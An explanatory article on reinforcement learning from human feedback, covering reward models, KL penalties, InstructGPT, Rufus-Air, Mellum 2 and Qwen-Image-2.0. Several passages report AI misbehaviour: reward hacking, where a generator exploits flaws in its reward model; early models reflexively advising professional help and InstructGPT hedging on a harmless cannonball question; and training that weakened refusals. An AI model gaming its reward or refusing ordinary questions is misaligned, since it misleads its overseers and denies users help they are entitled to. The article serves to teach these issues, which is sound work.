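# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Fine-Tuning Language and Image Models

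## What RLHF is and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a generative model, such as a chatbot's language model or a text-to-image system, using people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, people pick which of two outputs for the same prompt they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each output a single score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the original model, the generator, to produce outputs that score higher. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and developers of image generators now use it too.

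### How the models produce text and images

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system draws one, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, is therefore a product:

$$p_\theta(w_1,\ldots,w_n)=p_\theta(w_1)\times p_\theta(w_2\mid w_1)\times\cdots\times p_\theta(w_n\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{n-1})$$

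Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. If a model gives "Cyril" a probability of 0.6 as the first token of its answer, and "Ramaphosa" 0.99 as the next, the two-token answer has a probability of $0.6 \times 0.99$, or about 0.59. Pretraining adjusts the weights to make a very large body of human text as probable as possible.

Most current image generators are diffusion models. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, explain, the starting point is a process that gradually corrupts real pictures until only random noise remains, and the network learns to run that process backwards. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, so that the rough layout appears first and the detail later. In the closely related flow models, the network outputs a velocity $v_\theta$, a direction in which to change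 the image, and each step is a short move along it:

$$x_{i+1}=x_i+(t_{i+1}-t_i)\,v_\theta(x_i;t_i,c)$$

Here $x_i$ is the current image, $t_i$ is the time, which runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (finished image), and $c$ is a numerical encoding of the prompt. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) used 40 steps to generate each image.

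Text or image, a generator amounts to a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, and RLHF needs a measure of how far one such distribution lies from another. The standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite if $P$ sometimes produces an output that has zero probability under $Q$. It also depends on the order of the distributions. For example, if only two replies are possible, and $P$ gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while $Q$ gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 from $P$ to $Q$ and 0.51 from $Q$ to $P$.

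Maximum-likelihood training, used to pretrain language models, is equivalent to minimising this quantity with the data as $P$ and the model as $Q$. In RLHF, $P$ is the generator being trained and $Q$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning began.

### Why matching the data is not enough

A model can match its training data closely and still respond poorly to users' requests. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model with pretraining only. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Text scraped from the web often changes topic like this. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and other fine-tuning, gives Bush's name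 and dates in office and stops.

Some of this improvement comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the pretrained model to imitate chosen example outputs. But SFT still maximizes likelihood, as pretraining does, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists three reasons why higher likelihood does not always mean higher quality. The objective treats important errors, such as invented facts, the same as unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also rewards the model for reproducing every human example, including the bad ones. And when the model generates text, it builds on its own earlier tokens, which can lead it into situations its training examples never covered.

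Training a model to imitate example replies also has a practical problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that good examples are expensive to write in quantity, and that for qualities like tone or creativity there is no single correct reply to imitate.

Image generators have the same trouble. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people to label pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.5 as good or bad matches to their prompts. When the prompt specified a number of objects ("Five dogs"), people labelled 61% of the pictures bad. The team had picked kinds of prompt that models tend to get wrong, so the figure overstates the everyday failure rate. A wrong count is easy to define, but much of what developers want from a picture is vaguer. McAllister and colleagues mention nicer composition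 and more expressive lighting, and observe that nobody can write this "true reward" down as a loss function. Developers can only optimise a measurable stand-in, and a model of human preferences is a common one.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and error against a numerical reward. At each step an agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. It chooses the action according to its policy $\pi(a\mid s)$, which assigns a probability to each possible action. The environment then returns a reward $r$ and a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over many episodes:

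$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes, the policy learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because this earns more reward.

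The same vocabulary carries over to generators, with some changes:

| Term | Thermostat | Language model | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Room temperature | The prompt | The prompt and the partly denoised picture |
| Action | Heater on or off | A complete reply | One denoising step |
| Policy | Rule for switching | The generator | The generator |
| Reward | Higher near 70°F | One score for the reply | One score for the finished picture |
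| Episode | A stretch of time | One prompt, one reply | One run from noise to picture |

For a language model, the episode usually ends after a single action, so there are no later rewards to discount and $\gamma$ is 1. What counts as an action is less settled for image models. Most methods treat each denoising step as an action, while McAllister and colleagues treat the whole denoising run as one.

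Textbook reinforcement learning problems come with a reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula will often produce behaviour that earns the reward without giving anyone what they wanted. The paper's alternative was to learn the reward from people.

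### Why people compare outputs

People could instead supply that information by demonstrating the right behaviour or by giving each attempt a mark. Demonstration fails when people can recognise a good result but cannot produce it. No human could have demonstrated a backflip for a simulated one-legged robot, but Christiano and colleagues taught it to do backflips with 900 comparisons of short video clips, using less than an hour of human time. For text, the obstacle is effort more than ability. Liu and colleagues note that judging which of two replies is better is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

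Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also found that people rating text struggled to make fine distinctions on a numerical scale. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons can help even when the scores are perfectly accurate. In one test, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that reported the true score of each clip. On the simulated robots, a reward model fitted to comparisons still worked much better than one fitted to those scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

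A comparison records which output won but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that models trained on feedback that also captured strength of preference earned better ratings. Seeing two outputs side by side can also distort judgement. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models acting as judges, found that pairwise judging magnified unimportant differences in tone and style, though it notes that marking outputs one at a time can miss subtle distinctions. Because ratings can be cheaper than comparisons, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) proposes starting with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to separate the good items from the rest, then gradually shifting to comparisons to rank the good ones.

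Comparisons are therefore most useful when both outputs are decent and the difference between them is hard to score. A generator that has been through SFT produces many such pairs. When the criterion is clear, a simpler label may be enough. Lee and colleagues used good/bad labels because anyone can check whether a picture shows five dogs, but they expected rankings to be more useful for artistic prompts.

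### One prompt, two replies

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. A person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, since political positions change. The person prefers the second reply. The prompt, the two replies and that choice make up one preference pair.

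The label is a single bit, so it does not show whether the person cared about the right name, the fuller answer or the polite caution. The reward model has to infer this from many thousands of other pairs.

The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose the untrained reward model gives the Zuma reply a score of 0.3 and the Ramaphosa reply 0.1. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual rule for turning a difference in scores into a probability of preference, then gives a 45% chance that a person prefers the Ramaphosa reply. The person did prefer it, so the training step adjusts the weights to raise its score and lower the other. After many pairs, the scores might be −0.8 for Zuma and 1.2 for Ramaphosa, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.

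Next comes the generator. It receives the prompt and produces fresh replies, called rollouts, which the reward model scores with no person involved. A policy-gradient algorithm then adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The quantity it maximises is the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

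Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the generator in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the generator produces the Ramaphosa reply four times as often as the reference model, the penalty is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the reward drops from 1.2 to 1.06. The average of the logarithm in this formula over the generator's own replies is the generator's KL divergence from the reference model.

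According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the generator from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its replies similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new replies and repeat the process. The process is the same for an image generator, with pairs of pictures instead of pairs of replies.

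### From simulated robots to text and images

Before 2017, researchers had fitted rewards to human preferences only on small problems. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. On eight robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. The method needed few comparisons because a reward model, fitted to human judgments of less than 1% of the agent's behavior, scored the rest.

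Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one task, the model had to continue book passages with vivid physical description. After it was trained on 5,000 human choices of the best of four continuations, people preferred its text to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well, because the tuned models mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

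Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models and closer supervision of labellers. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained with human feedback on Reddit posts, to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Part of the advantage came from longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the preference for the feedback-trained models by only about five percentage points. This was strong evidence that the training objective could matter more than size. Two years later, OpenAI applied the same method to general instructions in InstructGPT.

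Text-to-image models followed in 2023. Lee and colleagues collected labels on about 27,000 pictures, fitted a reward model to them and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion. In half of the test cases, at least seven of nine raters judged the tuned model's pictures the better match to the prompt, though image quality was slightly worse. The team trained on a fixed set of generated pictures, weighting each by its score. They expected reinforcement learning in the strict sense to give better models, but did not use it because it would have needed much more tuning and engineering. In 2026, McAllister and colleagues described reinforcement learning as a standard technique for fine-tuning image generators.

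## Where RLHF goes in the training pipeline

Developers rarely use RLHF alone. A language model usually goes through pretraining and SFT first. Many models now also go through reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking each output, for example by running unit tests on generated code. The benefit of RLHF depends on how much these other stages have already done and on whether anyone can write a program that recognises a good output.

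### What each stage adds

Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, and SFT gets it to answer in the format its developers want. SFT also affects whether reinforcement learning can work. Reinforcement learning makes the better outputs more probable, so the model must already produce some outputs that are better than others. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a language model that looked up answers with a search engine. At first, all its queries were malformed. Every attempt failed the format check and earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, and training with the same reward function began to work.

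However, a model that copies its examples perfectly is only as good as whoever wrote them, and no set of examples covers every case in which the agent must decide whether to search again. With a verifiable reward, developers can train the model by checking its final result, without demonstrating the steps to reach it. Flattery and padding don't help an answer pass a unit test, although they can inflate its score from a reward model.

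The check can still measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The gains can also be narrower than they look. In Verma's small-scale experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. It raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three.

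SFT suits a format, a tone or a fixed procedure for which good examples exist. If a program can check the result, a verifiable reward is usually the safer signal. RLHF is worth using when people can tell a good output from a bad one but no program can, as with a short story or a tactful reply. Some products need all three. Verma trained a web agent with SFT, then on preferences, then with verifiable rewards, because an agent that talks to users has to do more than give correct answers.

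### The case for leaving RLHF out

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained its open-weight coding assistant Mellum 2 without RLHF. Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* that a program could check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data. A reward model would only have added noise, possibly enough to obscure the useful part of the training signal. About 45% of the roughly 260,000 prompts were code or mathematics, and the rest covered tool use, instruction following, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions.

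The approach worked on such tasks. For the version of Mellum 2 that answers without first reasoning at length, scores rose from 43.1 to 66.3 on a test of multi-turn tool calling and from 29.9 to 41.7 on competition mathematics. The checks were probably less clear-cut than the argument implies, because the reward system also used a language model to grade free-form answers.

A reward for correctness does not specify anything else about the reply. In an early run, this version of the model began to repeat thinking-aloud phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in its answers. Near the end of that run, the average mathematics reply contained 7.3 such words. Kojic and colleagues added a penalty for them, and the average in the final run was 0.6. A hand-written rule could fix this fault because the words were easy to recognise, but condescension or dullness would be much harder to catch that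 way.

The model also became less safe. Its rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 8.4% after SFT to 23.1% after reinforcement learning. Kojic and colleagues attribute this to preference training's known tendency to weaken refusals, but this stage used no human preference labels, so reinforcement learning on other rewards can evidently have the same effect. Conversational performance barely changed. In JetBrains' own head-to-head test, judged by a language model, the win rate against an older model went from 66.7% to 68.1%. There is therefore a good case for skipping RLHF when training a coding tool, but a much weaker one when training a general assistant.

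### InstructGPT, the template

A general assistant has to handle whatever its users type. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. About 57% of the customer prompts in the paper's data asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, which are easier to score automatically.

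The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a test of how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. These labellers wrote the first prompts themselves, because GPT-3's users seldom typed plain instructions. OpenAI then put an early model, trained only on the labellers' demonstrations, on its public test interface, and the people who tried it supplied most of the later prompts. Training had three steps:

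1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Labellers wrote good replies, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Training went through the data 16 times, even though the loss on held-out examples began to worsen after the first pass, because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving.
2. **Reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine replies, which gives 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. The team fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for generators of every size, up to 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model would have cost far more compute, and its training could be unstable.
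3. **Reinforcement learning.** The SFT model wrote replies to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, updated the generator. This step needed no new labels. A KL penalty kept the generator close to the SFT model.

Most of the comparisons came from SFT models, and some came from models trained with PPO. For the largest model, SFT and reinforcement learning together took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

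Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Models with SFT alone ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and the RLHF models, so the demonstrations account for part of the gain and the comparisons for the rest. On tasks such as summarisation, where the reply should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

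Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Tasks in public collections tend to be ones that a program can mark, while customers mostly wanted help with other kinds of task. This comparison is the study's best evidence for matching the training signal to how the model will be used.

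InstructGPT learned from the preferences of 40 people. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, favoured it about as often as the first, so the model had not merely picked up the quirks of its own labellers. But both groups came from the same two suppliers, so the result may not extend to other people. The researchers' instructions also shaped what the training labellers rewarded. For example, the researchers asked them to reward humility about what the model knows, and the model learned to hedge. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Labellers also put helpfulness first during training, and when a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote text more toxic than GPT-3's.

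### Skills lost during RLHF

Despite the gains, the models did worse than GPT-3 after PPO on several public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common sense), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax" and worry that a high tax would push developers towards models that are more capable but less aligned.

Their remedy was to keep some pretraining going during reinforcement learning. Each update combined the usual reward with a term that raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text:

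$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

The first part is the penalised reward from the South African president example, averaged over prompts and replies. In the second part, $z$ is a passage from the pretraining data and $\lambda$ sets how much that data counts. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives plain RLHF. The released InstructGPT models were trained with both parts.

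Scores recovered on all the affected benchmarks, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked the outputs about as much as before.

Strengthening the KL penalty, which seems simpler, worked less well than mixing in pretraining text. It substantially reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference made little difference. This is probably because the penalty applies only to replies to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't directly train the model on anything else, whereas the pretraining text covers a much wider range.

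### Rufus-Air: RLHF as the last of eight stages

By 2026, developers had added several training stages between SFT and RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team trained a model in eight stages, each starting from the result of the previous one. The team began with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open pretrained model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are active for each token.

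| Stage | What the model learns from | Result on one target benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 million examples to imitate | Simple instructions (IFEval): 88.3, against 83.0 for the official GLM-4.5-Air |
| Reasoning | Programs that check final answers | Science questions (GPQA): 68.2 → 73.5 |
| Coding | Unit tests | Programming contests (LiveCodeBench): 68.6 → 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a language-model judge | Long conversations (Multi-challenge): 31.1 → 55.8 |
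| General agent | A check on the final state of a simulated service | Customer service (Tau2-Retail): 74.0 → 83.8 |
| Coding agent | Each task's own tests | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified): 65.6 → 67.8 |
| Search agent | A language-model judge with the known answer | Difficult web searches (BrowseComp): 34.2 → 37.2 |
| RLHF | A reward model | Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2): 38.6 → 53.0 |

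Chang and colleagues ordered the stages partly from basic skills to advanced ones and partly by how easily a model could game the reward. Unit tests are hard to game, so coding comes early. RLHF comes last because a reward model judging open-ended text is the most exposed to reward hacking, in which the generator raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. The instruction-following stage is an exception. It uses a language-model judge but runs before two agent stages whose rewards are harder to game. The team explains that the model already followed instructions fairly well, which left little room for the judge to cause problems.

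They argue that putting RLHF last gives a gameable reward less time to act on the model, though each reward acts only during its own stage, wherever that stage falls. A clearer advantage is that no later stage starts from a model that has already learned to exploit the reward model, but this also means that no later stage can repair any damage from that exploitation.

No order of stages protects what the model learned earlier, because every stage changes the same weights. The coding-agent stage raised the SWE-bench score to 67.8, but it had fallen back to 65.6 in the finished model. Chang and colleagues did not run the test between the search and RLHF stages, so it is unclear which stage caused the drop. They report that their order worked but do not claim it is the best.

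Verma uses the opposite order, with preferences before verifiable rewards, for a different reason: to do the stable, low-compute training first. This makes more sense given that Verma's preference stage used DPO, which needs no reward model or rollouts. Neither source compares the two orders directly, so the choice remains a matter of engineering judgement.

#### The RLHF stage

The Amazon team added RLHF because final replies had grown longer over the earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because no earlier stage had explicitly checked them for harmful or incoherent content. They used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model that anyone can download, and commissioned no new human labels anywhere in the pipeline.

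They still needed prompts, and three choices failed:

- HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, made the model noticeably worse at coding and at following instructions when the team used it unfiltered.
- HelpSteer3, a more varied set, was too difficult for the reward model to score reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined.
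- Instruction-following and agent prompts did not suit the stage at all, because the reward model could not tell reliably whether a reply met a complex set of constraints.

The team settled on HH-RLHF after removing every example with a missing, empty or otherwise degenerate reply, which cut the dataset from 112,052 examples to 75,815. They trained on only the prompts, not the replies or labels, using GRPO, another policy-gradient algorithm.

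A length penalty lowered the scores of overlong replies, but only if those scores were positive.

The stage raised the model's win rate against a 2023 GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. The rate rose by 6.0 points on the hard-prompt part (83.1% to 89.1%) and by 14.4 points on creative writing, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Scores on the instruction-following and mathematics tests monitored during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points, so this time RLHF did little harm to the abilities those tests measure.

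Even so, the finished model won only 53.0% of the creative-writing comparisons, against 60.3% for the official GLM-4.5-Air, which another team had built from the same base. RLHF closed part of the gap, but it is unclear whether the earlier stages had created it, because the team reports no Arena-Hard score from before the search stage. The team also reports no benchmark for harmful content, although harmlessness was one of the aims.

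#### Is this still human feedback?

Chang and colleagues define RLHF as reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, as opposed to learning directly from human labels, and the stage fits that definition. It also uses human feedback indirectly, through the Skywork reward model, whose makers curated its preference data with a combination of human and AI work.

The process still differs substantially from InstructGPT's. OpenAI's labellers compared replies from the models in training, under instructions that the researchers wrote and could revise. In the Rufus-Air pipeline, nobody compared the model's replies during training, and a language model judged the final result. The term "RLHF" still fits the algorithm, but it no longer implies that people reviewed the outputs. The team saved the cost of labelling but inherited the preferences and weaknesses of a reward model built for other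 purposes. Two of its three failed prompt choices failed because the reward model could not score the prompts reliably. New comparisons on those prompts might have helped, but the team had ruled them out.

### Qwen-Image-2.0: the same stages for pictures

Image generators go through similar stages. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that creates images from text and edits existing ones. Pretraining took 700,000 steps on images of up to 512 pixels. Another 250,000 steps of continual pretraining raised the maximum resolution to 2,048 pixels and the share of editing examples from 10% to 30%. SFT took only about 10,000 steps, on strictly filtered and partly hand-picked images. RLHF came next, but the report gives no step count for it.

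SFT has a different job in image models than in chatbots. Image models are pretrained on pictures paired with captions, so they can already respond to prompts before SFT. SFT mainly makes their pictures more attractive, which is closer to the purpose of RLHF.

For RLHF the team built five rewards, each from its own set of human preference labels. Three apply to new pictures:

- aesthetic quality, such as composition, lighting and texture
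- how well the picture matches the prompt
- the realism of people, including anatomy, faces, skin and hair

The other two apply to edits, and measure whether the model made the change the user asked for and whether it kept the rest of the picture the same. These goals conflict, since a model trained only to make the change could redraw the whole scene, and one trained only for consistency could return the original.

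The team put all five rewards on comparable scales and changed their weights during training so that the model would not over-optimise any one of them. They also changed the mix of prompts between tasks. They do not give the weights or a rule for adjusting them, which makes this part of the method hard to reproduce. They trained the model with a version of GRPO adapted to diffusion models, and used guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt, only while generating rollouts.

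Zhao and colleagues' system sorts bad outputs by cause. If the model has seen too few examples of something, the team adds training data. If it has the ability but misreads the request, they improve a separate language model that rewrites users' prompts. They change the RLHF rewards only when they trace a fault to insufficient reinforcement learning. This division is sensible because a reward can only reinforce pictures that the model is able to produce.

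The evidence that RLHF helped is thin. Zhao and colleagues show pictures from before and after the stage, and report better texture and realism in new images and better consistency in edits. They give no preference rates or benchmark scores for the comparison. In April 2026 the model ranked ninth on LMArena, a public site where people choose between pictures without knowing which models made them. That ranking compares it with other companies' models, so it doesn't show how much of its quality came from RLHF.

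The team also trained a faster model, which needs 4 network evaluations per picture instead of 40 steps but may not have the benefit of RLHF. They used distillation, which trains a fast model to match the output of a slow one, and the slow model was the base version from before RLHF. In the published pictures, the fast model's output looks similar to the RLHF version's, but without measurements it is impossible to tell how much of the RLHF improvement the fast model has.

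Of the three projects, only InstructGPT has human judgements of what RLHF itself changed:

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Rufus-Air (2026) | Qwen-Image-2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | Pretraining, SFT | Pretraining by another team, SFT, six stages of reinforcement learning | Pretraining, continual pretraining, SFT |
| Source of preferences | About 40 contractors ranking replies | An existing open reward model | A separate set of human labels for each reward |
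| Reward | One model, 6 billion parameters | One model, 8 billion parameters, with a length penalty | Five rewards with changing weights |
| Protection against side effects | KL penalty and pretraining text | Filtered prompts, tests of other skills | Shifting weights between rewards |
| Evidence for the RLHF stage | Human comparisons with the SFT model and GPT-3 | Win rates before and after, judged by a language model | Pictures before and after |

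## Collecting human comparisons

A reward model learns only from human comparisons, so how developers collect them affects the fine-tuned generator. Developers choose the prompts, the models that produce the outputs, the labellers and the question the labellers answer.

### Choosing prompts and outputs

Prompts should resemble the requests the finished model will get. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and kept at most about 200 prompts from any one organisation, so that no single customer's product dominated.

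Labellers can also write the prompts as they go. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, about any task they liked. At each turn the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from that reply. Each conversation gave about four comparisons.

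To collect harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had workers try to provoke the model and pick the *more harmful* reply each time. This exposed the model's weaknesses, but the data contained few examples of good answers to someone who keeps pressing a harmful request. Some early models responded to any remotely sensitive question by advising the user to seek professional help, which Bai and colleagues partly blame on how they collected the data. They recommend asking workers to pick the better reply instead.

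The choice of which outputs to pair also matters. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, argue that a choice between two excellent pictures reveals little, while a choice between two poor ones gives the model no good example to learn from. In tests on text, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that the best pairing depends on whether the pairs are used to fine-tune a model directly or to train a reward model. Random pairs improved the directly fine-tuned model more than the original pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset (by 0.046 versus 0.037, averaged over four benchmarks scored from 0 to 1), but the original pairs produced the better reward model.

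### What a ranking saves

A labeller who ranks $K$ outputs for one prompt settles every pair among them:

$$\binom{K}{2}=\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

InstructGPT's labellers produced 6 pairwise comparisons by ranking four replies and 36 by ranking nine. If they had labelled those 36 pairs separately, they would have had to read 72 replies instead of 9.

However, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine replies carry less information than 36 separate choices. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows. Nine replies can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking holds at most 18.5 bits of information, compared with 36 bits for 36 unrelated choices. For four replies, a ranking holds at most 4.6 bits, compared with 6 bits for six unrelated choices. Misjudging one reply out of nine can also reverse eight pairs.

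When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. This also saved computation, because the network processed each reply once instead of once for every pair that included it.

### What to ask

InstructGPT's labellers rated each reply from 1 to 7 overall, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice, and then ranked the replies. The reward model was trained only on the rankings, which combine all these qualities into one judgement.

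Separate labels for each quality allow separate rewards, like those in Qwen-Image-2.0, but annotators still use numerical scales inconsistently. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for video, cites one dataset in which a trial of multi-level scoring had a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. The paper also cites a project whose yes-or-no checklists reached about 89% agreement. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the 89% includes agreement by chance. Two people who each answered "no" to a random 90% of questions would agree 82% of the time.

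When a labeler can't tell which of two outputs is better, forcing a choice adds noise. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties in the rankings and dropped them from training. Bai and colleagues asked how strong each preference was and discarded the weakest ones.

Some evidence supports discarding weak preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people judge the same pairs twice, and they favoured the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but a preference that fails to recur about four times in ten is weak evidence of what people want. Developers can instead keep the weak preferences and train the reward model on how strong each preference is. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Meta did this for its Llama 2 models, recording four degrees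 of preference and training the reward model to score the two replies further apart when the preference was stronger.

### Guidelines and labellers

Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines for labellers and revised them throughout the project. For the final evaluations, they told labellers to favour the more truthful and harmless reply in most cases. Labellers could choose the other reply only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low. In borderline cases, labellers were to choose the reply they would rather get from a customer assistant.

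Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data would make up for lighter checking. Although they told workers that lying isn't helpful, workers often preferred replies with broken web links, and they were unlikely to catch subtler errors.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built the reward models that Rufus-Air later used and measured how much guidance helps annotators. The same annotators checked three comparable sets of existing preference pairs, and the team trained a reward model on each checked set. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks.

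| What annotators had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task, the qualities to look for and a guideline for that pair | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 3.2 |

The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the gain from unaided annotators could be due to chance, but the gain from the full procedure is too large to explain that way.

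Annotators may disagree even when the criteria are clear. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged outputs against a written criterion for each comparison. The team removed 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not agree.

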